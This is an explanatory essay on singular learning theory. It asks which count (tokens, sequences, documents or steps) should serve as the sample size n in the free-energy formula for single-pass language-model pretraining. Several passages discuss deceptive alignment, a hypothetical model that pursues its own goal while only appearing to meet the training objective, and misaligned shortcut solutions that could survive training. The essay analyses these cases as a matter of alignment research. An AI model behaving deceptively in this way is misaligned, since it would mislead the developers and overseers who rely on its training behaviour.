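# What counts as the sample size when a language model is pretrained in a single pass

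## The free-energy formula and the facts of a pretraining run

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over more than twenty years. It describes how a learner with many adjustable parameters shifts its belief from some parameter settings to others as data accumulate. It covers neural networks, for which the standard large-sample results of statistics fail. Its main results depend on n, the number of independent observations the learner has seen. In most statistical work n is easy to identify, such as the number of patients in a trial. But developers train large language models on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), usually in a single pass, and n could be the number of tokens, documents or training steps, among other counts. These counts differ by factors of thousands or millions,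 so the theory's predictions depend heavily on which one is used.

### Loss, prior, posterior and free energy

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and w denotes one complete setting of them. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 nats. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which lowers the average loss on ordinary text.

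Let L_n(w) be the average loss of parameter setting w over n observations. The total loss is then n L_n(w), and exp(−n L_n(w)) is the probability that w assigns to the whole data set.

A Bayesian learner never commits to one w. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over settings that expresses which are plausible before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by exp(−n L_n(w)) and rescales the result so that it sums to one. This gives the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the data. The free energy is the negative log of the rescaling factor:

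F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

In words, it is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the data, averaged over the prior.

Suppose a model of a coin allows only two heads probabilities, 0.5 and 0.9, with a prior of one half on each, and the coin lands heads ten times in a row. The two settings give that outcome probabilities of about 0.001 and 0.349. The average is 0.175, and its negative log, the free energy, is 1.74 nats. The loss with the 0.9 setting alone would have been 1.05 nats. The remaining 0.69 nats is about log 2, the extra loss from putting half the prior on a setting that fit the data poorly.

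Restricting the integral to a region of parameter space defines that region's free energy. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Posterior probability falls exponentially as free energy rises, so a region whose free energy is ten nats lower than another's has about 22,000 times as much posterior probability.

### The formula and the learning coefficient

When the settings form a continuum, the extra loss from not knowing the best one in advance depends on how much of the prior lies close to it. Let L(w) be the average loss over the whole distribution the data come from, let w₀ be a setting that minimises L, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings whose L is within ε of the minimum. After n observations, a setting that is worse than w₀ by ε has accumulated roughly nε nats more loss. This difference is negligible if ε is far below 1/n, but if ε is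 far above 1/n, the factor e^(−nε) makes the worse setting's contribution negligible. Only settings within about 1/n of the minimum therefore still contribute much, and the extra loss from not knowing them in advance is −log V(1/n).

Watanabe found the general form of V. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Putting ε = 1/n into −log V gives the free-energy formula:

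F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows, so log n eventually becomes much larger. The argument above leaves out sampling noise, which the full proof has to control. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians new to the field, states the theorem with its conditions, and Watanabe's review, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), gives a sharper version of the remainder.

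In the regular models of textbook statistics, each parameter setting gives a different distribution, and the loss is bowl-shaped around its single minimum. With d parameters, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose radius grows as √ε and volume as ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2 and m = 1, and each parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy regardless of the data.

Neural networks are singular, which means that the regular conditions fail. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, one can scale up the weights entering a unit and scale down those leaving it by the same factor without changing the output. Levine's toy case shows the effect on volume. Take two parameters a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss within one millionth of the minimum have an area of about 0.000003.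 If the loss is a²b², the minimum is the whole cross formed by the two axes, and the area is about 0.03, ten thousand times as large. The learning coefficient λ is 1 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second, which has multiplicity 2. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, gives a simpler example in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a loss depends on ten parameters but looks like a sum of only eight squares near its minimum, the loss is flat in two directions and λ is 8/2, or 4, instead of 5.

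The theory calls a solution simple when λ is small, which means that near-optimal parameter settings are plentiful. Furman and Lau's *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerated error, already small, is halved. In a singular model λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller, but how much smaller is hard to say for any network of practical interest. Furman and Lau noted that nobody had yet calculated λ for a deep nonlinear network, and the values quoted for language models are estimates from sampling, which itself requires a value of n.

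The λ defined so far describes the whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition inside a small ball around one minimum. The volume exponent in that ball is the solution's local learning coefficient. The free-energy formula holds for the ball, with its own loss and λ, provided that no equally good setting nearby is more degenerate. This local version is the one that matters for trained networks because it gives each competing solution its own free energy. When one solution has lower loss and another has lower λ, which of them holds more of the posterior depends on n.

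### What the theorem requires of n

The n observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. If that distribution changes, both L(w₀) and λ may change. The value of λ depends on the data distribution as well as the network, because the distribution determines which settings count as near-optimal.

The model must also stay fixed, with one parameter space, one prior, and one rule that turns parameters into probabilities. The log-probabilities must be analytic functions of the parameters (a strong form of smoothness).

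The formula also describes only what happens as n goes to infinity, and doesn't specify how large n must be for the formula to be accurate. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to the search for computer programs that fit data, warns that some of the lower-order terms may play a significant role at finite n.

The remaining condition, relatively finite variance, concerns the difference between the loss of a setting w and the loss of w₀ on a single observation. For every w, the average of the square of this difference must be at most a constant times its mean. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), which states the theorem with its hypotheses in full, notes that all optimal settings must therefore give the same predictions. The theorem needs this because if two settings had equal average loss but predicted differently, one better on code and the other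 on prose, their total losses on a sample would differ by a random amount of order √n. At n = 10^6 that is about 1,000, while log n is about 14, so the random difference would be much larger than the complexity term.

The variance condition holds automatically if some setting of the model reproduces the data distribution exactly. Levine assumes for simplicity that such a setting exists, but this is surely false for a language model trained on web text. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) extends the theory to models that cannot represent the true distribution, but it has to assume the variance condition, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that assumption is for real data.

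n appears twice in the formula, as the multiplier of the loss and inside the logarithm that multiplies λ. Raising n from a thousand to a million makes every difference in average loss count a thousand times as much, but it only doubles the second term, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats per unit of λ. An error in n therefore affects the first term much more than the second. For a given training run, the number that seems right as the multiplier may also differ from the one that seems right inside the logarithm.

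### How published pretraining runs depart from this

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of a large recent run. It describes how a German consortium trained Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion parameters. Each optimizer step (one update of the weights) used 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 25 million tokens in total. The main run took 1,056,000 steps and used 26.6 trillion tokens.

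The developers drew about 20 trillion of those tokens from a broad mixture of web text, code, mathematics and other sources, and held the learning rate (the size of each update) constant after a short warm-up. They then switched to a second mixture, richer in high-quality web text, reasoning and German, and cut the learning rate a hundredfold over the next 5 trillion tokens. The training loss dropped sharply at the switch, which the report attributes to the change of data set. In the theorem's terms, L(w₀) changed partway through the sample.

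The run made close to a single pass over each mixture. The first held about 23 trillion tokens, of which the run consumed 20 trillion, or 87%. The second held 6.3 trillion, and the run drew about 6.6 trillion from it, slightly more than one pass. But Droste and colleagues count each source in a mixture as its raw tokens times the number of epochs (full passes) they assigned to it, so a single pass over the mixture is a single pass over a source only if that number is one.

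A smaller run comes closer to the pure case. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, reports 100,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, which covered 9% of a 2.28-trillion-token corpus without repeating any of it. But the run then switched to question-and-answer text for a further 47,684 steps, with the loss computed only on the answers. In that stage the model processed more tokens than the loss was computed on, so counting observations in tokens could mean either number.

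Developers call this later stage, between pretraining proper and fine-tuning, mid-training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that lasted 150,000 steps and 1.26 trillion tokens, with the sampling weight split equally between the old pretraining mixture and a new corpus. Sequence length rose over three phases from 4,096 to 16,384 to 65,536 tokens, and the developers cut the number of sequences per step from 2,048 to 512 to 128 to keep each step at about 8.4 million tokens. The amount of data per step was therefore constant if counted in tokens, but sixteen times smaller in the last phase than in the first if counted in sequences.

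Developers commonly change the data mixture during training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Apple trained its foundation model on 6.3 trillion tokens and then on another trillion with less low-quality web text and more code and mathematics. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 models on 8 trillion tokens in general pretraining and 1 trillion in mid-training.

Even the model, meaning the function that a given set of weights computes, can change during a pretraining run. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a network of 314 billion parameters in which one internal multiplier was gradually lowered from two to one during pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens, to prevent extreme activations.

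### The reference run

The examples from here on use an invented run with round numbers. It has N = 10^13 tokens and B = 10^7 tokens per step, so it takes T = 10^6 steps. Each sequence is 10^4 tokens long, which makes a thousand sequences per step and a billion in all. The model has 5 × 10^11 parameters. Each token is used in only one step, though some examples add repeated data or a change of mixture.

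| Run | Tokens | Tokens per step | Steps | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S, main run | 26.6 trillion | 25.2 million | 1,056,000 | 8,192 |
| LLM-jp-4, mid-training only | 1.26 trillion | 8.4 million | 150,000 | 4,096 to 65,536 |
| *Closing the Loop*, both stages | 0.31 trillion | 2.1 million | 147,684 | 4,096 |
| Reference run | 10 trillion | 10 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The reference run has almost exactly the same number of steps as Soofi S, and its total tokens and tokens per step are within a factor of three of Soofi S's. It has about sixteen times as many parameters as Soofi S but only 1.6 times as many as Motif 3, which was trained on a similar number of tokens. Unlike the reference run, Soofi S and Motif 3 are mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a small part of the network. Motif 3 uses about 13 billion of its 314 billion parameters for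 any one token.

The comparison uses openly documented models. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases include little more than a total token count. The largest commercial runs may well be several times larger than the reference run, but that difference is tolerable here because the candidates for n range from 10^6 to 10^13.

### Why alignment researchers use the formula

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Much of it concerns a problem that testing cannot solve, because two networks can fit the same training data by different internal mechanisms and then behave differently on inputs unlike any in training. A theory of which mechanism training selects would be very useful, and many arguments in the field rely on the informal claim that training prefers simple solutions. Levine presents the free-energy formula as the theory's precise version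 of this claim, with "simple" meaning a small λ, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) makes a similar claim for networks that learn from rewards. Levine adds that a simple solution may still be a shortcut that only mimics the intended behaviour. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which makes the alignment case for the theory, acknowledges that most of its results concern Bayesian learning and that ordinary training need not find the most probable parameters. Even someone who accepts the Bayesian picture needs a value for n to know how strong the preference for simplicity is, because the formula treats an increase of one in λ as equivalent to an increase of (log n)/n nats in average loss. In the reference run that is 0.000014 nats if n is the number of steps and 0.000000000003 if it is the number of tokens. The theory does not specify which to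 use, and Murfet said in the AXRP interview that "the relation between N and training is unclear."

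## How the sample size sets the trade-off between loss and complexity

Suppose a network could settle into either of two solutions. The simple one has learning coefficient λ_s and average loss L_s. The complex one has a higher coefficient, λ_c, but a lower loss, L_c. Let ΔL = L_s − L_c be the loss that the complex solution saves on each observation, and let Δλ = λ_c − λ_s be its extra complexity, so that both differences are positive. Subtracting the complex solution's local free energy from the simple one's, and dropping the terms that grow more slowly than log n, gives

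F(simple) − F(complex) ≈ n ΔL − Δλ log n

When the right-hand side is positive, the complex solution has the lower free energy and holds more of the posterior. The two solutions are level when

n ΔL = Δλ log n

The n that satisfies this equation is the crossover size. The posterior puts more weight on the simple solution below that size and on the complex one above it. Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains this in terms of uncertainty. A small dataset isn't enough to show which solution is better, so most of the learner's belief goes to the one that occupies more volume. A large enough dataset shows that the narrower solution has lower loss.

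### Finding the crossover

The condition is easy to solve by trial when written as n = (Δλ/ΔL) log n. If the extra complexity is one million, the saving is 0.0001 nats per token, and n counts tokens, then Δλ/ΔL is 10^10, and n settles at about 2.6 × 10^11 after a few substitutions. The reference run passes that point after about 26,000 of its million steps.

The posterior then switches quickly from favoring one solution to favoring the other. Near the crossover, each further token adds almost 0.0001 nats to the log odds, so 100,000 tokens shift the odds by a factor of more than ten thousand. The reference run processes a hundred times as many tokens in a single step. An optimizer could not move from one solution to the other in a hundredth of a step, so training would lag behind the posterior even with the right value of n.

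Counting tokens instead of steps in the reference run raises n from 10^6 to 10^13, which multiplies n ΔL by ten million but Δλ log n by only 2.2.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, keep one more term, a constant for each region of parameter space that absorbs the region's prior probability and the slowly growing terms. They confirmed the predicted switch in a small autoencoder. Adding the difference between two regions' constants to the right-hand side moves the crossover. The constant can be very large in a big network, and it matters for the choice of unit.

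### One run, counted five ways

Suppose the complex solution in the reference run has an extra complexity of Δλ = 10^6, the amount that two million parameters would add to a regular model. This is small for a network of this size, whose learning coefficient could in principle be as high as 2.5 × 10^11. Rearranging the crossover condition shows that the complex solution is preferred only if it lowers the loss by at least Δλ log n / n per token over the whole run.

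If n counts tokens, log n is 29.9 and the complex solution must lower the loss by 3 × 10^-6 nats per token. A mechanism that improved the prediction of one token in 330,000 by one nat would be enough.

If n counts sequences, log n is 20.7 and the complex solution must save 0.021 nats per sequence. The saving needed per token depends on how one defines the loss of a sequence. If it is the sum over the sequence's 10^4 tokens, the saving is 2 × 10^-6 nats per token, close to the previous figure. If it is the average over those tokens, the saving is 0.021 nats per token, about ten thousand times as much, and the mechanism would have to gain a nat on one token in 48.

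If n counts steps and the loss of a step is the average over its tokens, the complex solution must save 13.8 nats per token to win. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5 nats, and loss cannot fall below zero, so no solution can save more than 11.5 nats over a uniform guess. The complex solution would therefore never win if n is counted this way.

| What n counts | n | Loss of one observation | Number multiplying the per-token loss | Saving needed per token (nats) |
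|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10^13 | Loss on the token | 10^13 | 0.0000030 |
| Sequences | 10^9 | Sum over 10^4 tokens | 10^13 | 0.0000021 |
| Sequences | 10^9 | Average over 10^4 tokens | 10^9 | 0.021 |
| Steps | 10^6 | Sum over 10^7 tokens | 10^13 | 0.0000014 |
| Steps | 10^6 | Average over 10^7 tokens | 10^6 | 13.8 |

The same arithmetic limits the total complexity of a trained network. For a trained solution to beat the uniform guesser, λ log n must be less than the total loss it saves, which is at most 11.5n, where n is the number multiplying the per-token loss. If n is 10^6, λ cannot exceed about 830,000. If n is 10^9, the limit is about 560 million. If n is 10^13, the limit is above the network's theoretical maximum λ, so it rules out nothing. A reliable finding that some frontier model has a λ in the tens of millions would therefore be strong evidence against taking n to be the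 number of steps, with averaged loss. Existing estimates of λ for large models cannot settle this so simply, because they already assume a value of n.

Published work uses more than one of these conventions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines n for a language model as the number of contexts (fixed-length stretches of text) and the loss as an average over the positions in a context. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines n as the number of pairs of a context and its next token. Both papers quote the same free-energy formula, but for the same text the product of n and the loss is larger in *Patterning* by a factor of the context length.

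Hoogland and colleagues note that their loss is not strictly a negative log-likelihood, because it includes terms from overlapping stretches of the same context. They got much the same estimates of λ with a loss that is strictly a negative log-likelihood. This is reassuring about λ but provides little evidence about n, because multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the exponent λ unchanged. Two conventions for counting n can therefore assign every solution the same complexity and still favor different solutions.

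### Why renaming the unit is harmless

The total loss of the reference run is the same whether one counts the run in tokens, sequences or steps, as long as the loss of each observation is the sum over its tokens. The posterior depends on the data only through this total, so it is also the same in all three cases, and the crossover should be too. Yet the savings in the table range from 1.4 to 3.0 millionths of a nat.

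The discrepancy comes from the terms that the crossover condition leaves out. Recall that the prior probability of settings within ε of the minimum is about c ε^λ. Let K be the number of tokens in a sequence. If the loss of a sequence is the sum over its tokens, it is K times the per-token loss. A setting that is within ε of the minimum in loss per sequence is then within ε/K of it in loss per token, and the volume of such settings is

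V(ε/K) ≈ c (ε/K)^λ = (c K^(−λ)) ε^λ

The exponent is the same as before, but the constant is smaller by a factor of K^λ, which adds λ log K to the free energy when we take the negative logarithm. Because n is also smaller by a factor of K, λ log n falls by λ log K, and the two changes cancel exactly.

For sequences of 10^4 tokens, log K is 9.2. With Δλ = 10^6, changing the unit from tokens to sequences shifts the constants of the two solutions relative to each other by 9.2 million nats. This is still a bounded remainder in the theorem, because it doesn't grow with n. But under the theorem, a bounded term can be comparable to the complexity term at any n that a real run reaches.

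In Levine's derivation of the regular case, the constant includes half the logarithm of the determinant of the curvature matrix at the minimum. Multiplying the loss by K multiplies each of the d curvatures by K and raises this term by (d/2) log K, which is λ log K for a regular model. The complexity term measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, which depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the number of observations.

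Averaging the loss over a sequence while counting the sequence as one observation divides the total loss by 10^4, with no compensating change elsewhere in the formula. Each token then counts as one ten-thousandth of an observation. The resulting posterior is much flatter and keeps weight on simple solutions that would have been ruled out long before the end of the run if each token had counted as a full observation. Averaging over a step reduces each token to one ten-millionth of an observation. These conventions are easy to adopt by accident because training software normally reports the average loss per token, and researchers think of learning curves in those units.

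The trade-off between loss and complexity depends on the scale of the loss as well as the sample size, as an example from reinforcement learning shows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* treats each trajectory, a complete episode of observations and actions, as one sample. It assigns the trajectory a likelihood equal to the exponential of minus its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best achievable. Because the regret covers the whole episode, this corresponds to summing a language model's loss over a sequence. Doubling every reward in the environment doubles the regret, which has the same effect on the posterior as doubling the number of trajectories. Rewards have no natural unit, so the number of trajectories alone does not determine how strongly the posterior favours simple policies. The paper's posterior therefore includes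 a free positive constant β that multiplies n, the number of trajectories. The loss in language modelling does have a natural unit, because it is a log-probability, but training need not use that scale.

### The effective sample size

A tempered posterior changes the weight given to the data by multiplying the total loss by an inverse temperature β before taking the exponential. At β = 0 it equals the prior, at β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and as β grows it concentrates on the best-fitting parameters. If n counts tokens, averaging the loss over each sequence is the same as setting β to 10^-4, and averaging over each step is the same as setting it to 10^-7.

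The trade-off depends on the product nβ. Wang and Murfet use a version of the posterior that replaces the loss on the sample with the average loss L(w) over the whole data distribution, and weights each parameter setting w by its prior times exp(−nβ L(w)). Because n and β appear only as a product in this version, a run with 10^13 tokens at β = 10^-4 has the same posterior as a run with 10^9 tokens at β = 1.

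This suggests a better question than "what is n?" The effective sample size N_eff is the number that, multiplying the per-token loss, would make a Bayesian posterior match what training does. The settings that matter in such a posterior are those within about 1/N_eff of the minimum, by the same argument that gave the original formula, so to leading order the free energy of a solution is

N_eff L + λ log N_eff

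and the crossover condition becomes N_eff ΔL = Δλ log N_eff. The loss here is always per token, so nobody has to decide whether a document or a token is the basic unit before asking how strongly training favours simplicity. N_eff need not be equal to the number of anything. It could be 10^13 because every token counts fully, or lower because tokens in a sequence are partly redundant, or lower still because the optimizer cannot use all the information that the data contain.

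N_eff determines how heavily complexity is weighted against loss, while the number of independent draws that the theorem requires determines how far the loss on the sample deviates from the average over the whole distribution. The two are equal in ordinary Bayesian inference on independent data, so one symbol has been enough, but the rest of the argument must distinguish them.

The definition also assumes that such a number exists, which is unproven. *You Are What You Eat* hypothesizes that the preference of gradient descent at step t changes as the posterior's does at some n that increases with t, but leaves open how fast n increases. Hoogland and colleagues call this relation an analogy.

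Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, studied 500 small networks learning modular addition. Of these, 168 showed grokking, meaning that they memorised the training data and only later began to generalise. The hypothesis was that the length of the delay depends exponentially on the free-energy difference between the memorising and generalising solutions, multiplied by an effective inverse temperature that reflects the learning rate, the batch size and other settings. Lakkapragada judged the trend consistent with this hypothesis, but the fit was weak, and in a second test, on a small autoencoder, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions. The free energy therefore appears to carry some information about when training changes solutions, but these experiments are far from determining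 the value of that multiplier.

### Two solutions with equal loss

Arguments in AI alignment often concern two mechanisms that fit the training data equally well. In that case ΔL is zero, the linear term vanishes, and the log of the posterior odds in favour of the simpler solution is

Δλ log N_eff

so that the odds are N_eff raised to the power Δλ. The simpler solution wins at any sample size above one, as long as Δλ is large enough for the omitted terms not to matter. In the reference run, log N_eff is 29.9 if N_eff is the number of tokens and 13.8 if it is the number of steps. The two counts agree on the direction, and they differ in the strength of the preference by a factor of 2.2.

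A factor of 2.2 is unimportant for most purposes. At Δλ = 1, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are 10^13 to one with the larger count and a million to one with the smaller. The difference matters only when the solutions are almost equally complex. At Δλ = 0.1, the odds are 20 to one and four to one, but the smaller terms of the formula also matter at this scale. If N_eff is 10^13, an advantage of one in multiplicity is worth 3.4 nats, as much as a difference of 0.11 in λ.

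Alignment researchers made similar arguments before anyone expressed them in terms of λ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term deceptive alignment for a hypothetical model that has its own goal and satisfies the training objective only as a means to that goal. Such a model could behave just like an aligned one during training.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares the problem to an image classification experiment. The training images fall into two classes that differ in both colour and shape, and the test images swap the colours. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well in training, but the network always learns to sort by colour. The text concludes that estimating the likelihood of deceptive alignment likewise requires working out which solution is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. Hoogland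 connects this to singular learning theory, and distinguishes two models that reach the same loss in different ways from two that behave identically on the training distribution but diverge in deployment.

The equal-loss rule applies directly to two mechanisms that make identical predictions on every training token, because their total losses are exactly equal. If they only have the same average loss over the data distribution, their total losses can still differ by a random amount of order √n, a case the theorem's variance condition excludes. Over 10^13 independent tokens, this difference would be around three million nats if their losses typically differed by one nat per token, which has the same effect as a difference of 100,000 in λ.

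Wang and Murfet tested the equal-loss rule experimentally. They trained small transformers to classify sequences of brackets, a task with two rules that both fit the training data perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. They estimated how each training example affects the λ of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise the λ of the one they did not want. After retraining on the reweighted data, a larger proportion of networks learned the rule they wanted.

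This is good evidence that λ is related to which solution ordinary training finds, although Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between gradient descent and the posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". It is not evidence about N_eff, because the rule predicts the same direction for any value of N_eff.

The sign of Δλ is a bigger gap in the equal-loss argument than the value of N_eff. Nobody has measured whether a deceptive model would have a larger or smaller λ than an aligned one. A deceptive model needs some machinery for working out what its trainers want, but an aligned model has to represent the intended goal in detail. At any plausible N_eff, the formula overwhelmingly favours whichever model has the smaller λ.

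### When the losses differ slightly

Counting tokens and counting steps as the sample size give the same answer only when the two losses are equal. Levine describes a standard case from reinforcement learning. An agent learned to play a video game where the aim was to collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when the researchers put the coin elsewhere. As long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, "move right" and "go to the coin" are equally good. Levine asks what happens if the coin is somewhere else in a small fraction ε of the training episodes, and poses this as an open problem for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent.

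In a Bayesian learner, the fraction ε of tokens on which the shortcut fails matters through the product of N_eff and ΔL. If each failure adds δ nats of loss, then ΔL is εδ, and the intended solution wins once N_eff εδ exceeds Δλ log N_eff. Suppose that in the reference run a shortcut fails on one token in a billion, or 10,000 tokens in total, that each failure adds 5 nats of loss, and that the intended behaviour has a λ that is higher by 1,000.

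If N_eff is the number of tokens, the shortcut's failures add 50,000 nats to its total loss, while its simplicity reduces the complexity term by only 29,900 nats, so the intended behaviour is favoured. If N_eff is the number of steps, the failures add 0.005 nats and the simplicity removes 13,800, so the shortcut is favoured. For the two to break even at N_eff = 10^6, the shortcut's average loss would have to be 0.014 nats per token higher, which would mean failing on about one token in 360.

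So two solutions count as equal in loss only if ΔL is well below Δλ log N_eff / N_eff. For a complexity difference of 1,000, this threshold is 3 × 10^-9 nats per token if every token counts. No ordinary evaluation can detect a difference this small. If the losses of two separately trained networks typically differed by 0.1 nats on a given token, detecting a difference of 3 × 10^-9 in their average losses would take about 10^15 test tokens, a hundred times as many as the run itself used. Test losses that match to four decimal places therefore don't establish that two networks count as equal in loss, unless N_eff is very low.

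*You Are What You Eat* bases its alignment argument on this trade-off. It compares a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has lower loss. Even if the aligned behaviour is the unique optimum for the training data, the posterior puts more weight on the misaligned solution as long as n/log n is below Δλ/ΔL. The paper argues that such shortcuts are likely to exist because human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, and a heuristic that complies with most of the examples can be much simpler.

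How worrying this is depends heavily on N_eff. If every token of the reference run counts, a shortcut that lowers λ by 10^6 survives to the end of training only if it raises the loss by less than three millionths of a nat per token. If N_eff is 10^9, it survives even if it raises the loss by up to 0.02 nats per token, which leaves room for many more failures. A low N_eff therefore makes dangerous solutions more likely to survive if they are shortcuts, but less likely if they need extra machinery.

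## Tokens, sequences or documents as the unit of evidence

The tokens of a text depend on one another. For example, a document that mentions a hospital in its first line will probably mention doctors later. The free-energy theorem requires independent observations, so it is unclear whether the reference run's 10^13 tokens count as 10^13 samples.

Statisticians ran into the same difficulty with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978 as a score for choosing between models. Apart from a factor of two, the BIC is the free-energy formula for a regular model, which adds a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter.

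### The dispute over clustered data

The derivation of the BIC uses independence at a single step, which *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (Shen and González, 2021) sets out. The derivation approximates the posterior by a bell curve around the best fit, whose width depends on the curvature of the total loss. When n observations are independent, the total curvature is n times the curvature from one observation. With d parameters, the determinant of the curvature matrix then contains a factor of n^d, and half the logarithm of that factor is the penalty (d/2) log n. When observations are dependent, the curvature can grow more slowly than n, and the penalty has to change.

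Statisticians have not agreed on which sample size n to use in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) when data are clustered, such as test scores of pupils grouped in schools. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (Cho, Wu and Naveiras, 2022) compared the major statistics packages. SPSS, R and Mplus use the number of pupils, while the SAS procedure for these models uses the number of schools. Textbooks also differ. With 100 schools of 50 pupils each, n is either 5,000 or 100, and the BIC penalty per parameter is either 4.3 or 2.3 nats. A parameter that improves the total log-likelihood by three nats is therefore worth including if n is the number of schools, but not if n is the number of pupils.

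A common compromise starts from the precision of an average. Suppose every pair of pupils in the same school has scores with correlation ρ. The average of m such scores has a variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as the average of m independent scores. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing by it gives an effective sample size of

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of observations and m is the cluster size. If ρ is 0.1 in the example, the design effect is 5.9 and the 5,000 pupils are worth about 850 independent ones. Testing more pupils in the same schools helps very little, because the effective size can never exceed 100/0.1, or 1,000. Cho and colleagues report a more general formula by Jones (2011), which sums the entries of each cluster's inverse correlation matrix. It reduces to the design effect when all the correlations within a cluster are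 equal.

But the design effect is the right correction only for some questions. It applies to the average score across all schools, because a good school raises all its pupils' scores together. It doesn't apply to the effect of homework on scores, if that effect is the same in every school and pupils within each school do different amounts of homework. Comparing pupils in the same school cancels whatever the school adds to all their scores.

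Cho and colleagues turned this into a formula by splitting the parameters that describe average effects into two groups and calculating how fast the curvature grows for each. For parameters that describe differences between clusters, or effects that vary from cluster to cluster, the penalty is ½ log(number of clusters). For effects that can be estimated within each cluster and are the same in all of them, it is ½ log(number of observations), so a single model can have two sample sizes.

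Text has a similar structure. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) model the probability of the next token as proportional to a product of two factors. One captures general linguistic regularities and is the same in every document. The other captures the document's context (their example is friends in a bar) and is drawn anew for each document. By the logic of the school example, the sample size would be near the number of tokens for weights that encode general grammar, and near the number of documents for weights that encode which contexts occur and how often.

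This is only an analogy, since Kong and colleagues say that their model isn't meant to generate text. Their theorem also scores only the last token of each document, so it cannot show how much the other tokens contribute. If the analogy holds, it makes little difference to the complexity term. With each sequence of the reference run counted as a document, a unit of λ adds 29.9 nats to that term for the token-level part of the network and 20.7 nats for the document-level part, a ratio of 1.4.

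### What each token adds

The dispute over the BIC concerns the n inside the logarithm. For the number that multiplies the loss, the chain rule of probability gives a clear answer. The probability of a document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so that

log p(x₁, …, x_m) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_m | x₁, …, x_(m−1))

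This identity holds no matter how strongly the tokens depend on one another. A language model computes these conditional probabilities, so its next-token losses on a document sum to the document's negative log-likelihood. A Bayesian learner that sums the loss over each document can therefore treat whole documents as the independent observations that the theorem requires. For the reference run, its posterior will still multiply the average loss per token by 10^13.

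Whether each token also adds a token's worth of information about the weights depends on whether the model can represent the true distribution of the text. The score of a token is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. In any given context, the average score over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, is the gradient of the sum of those probabilities. The sum is always one, so the average score is zero.

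If the weights w₀ reproduce the true distribution, each token's score has mean zero given the tokens before it. The scores are then martingale differences, so they are uncorrelated even if the tokens are strongly dependent. The variance of a document's total score is therefore the sum of the variances of its tokens' scores, and it equals the curvature of the expected loss. Information adds up token by token, with no design effect.

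The chain rule doesn't make every observation equally informative, which is why the model in the school example can be perfectly correct and yet 50 pupils are worth only 8.5 independent ones. After seeing 49 pupils from a school, a learner can predict the fiftieth mostly from those 49 and hardly needs the average across all schools. With ρ = 0.1, the fiftieth pupil adds about 1/38 as much information about that average as the first pupil did. Similarly, the first sentence of a document carries most of the information about which kinds of document exist, but every sentence provides evidence about syntax. So if the model is correct, the token count is the right sample size for the loss, and the unequal information affects the complexity term and its constants.

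### When the model cannot represent the text

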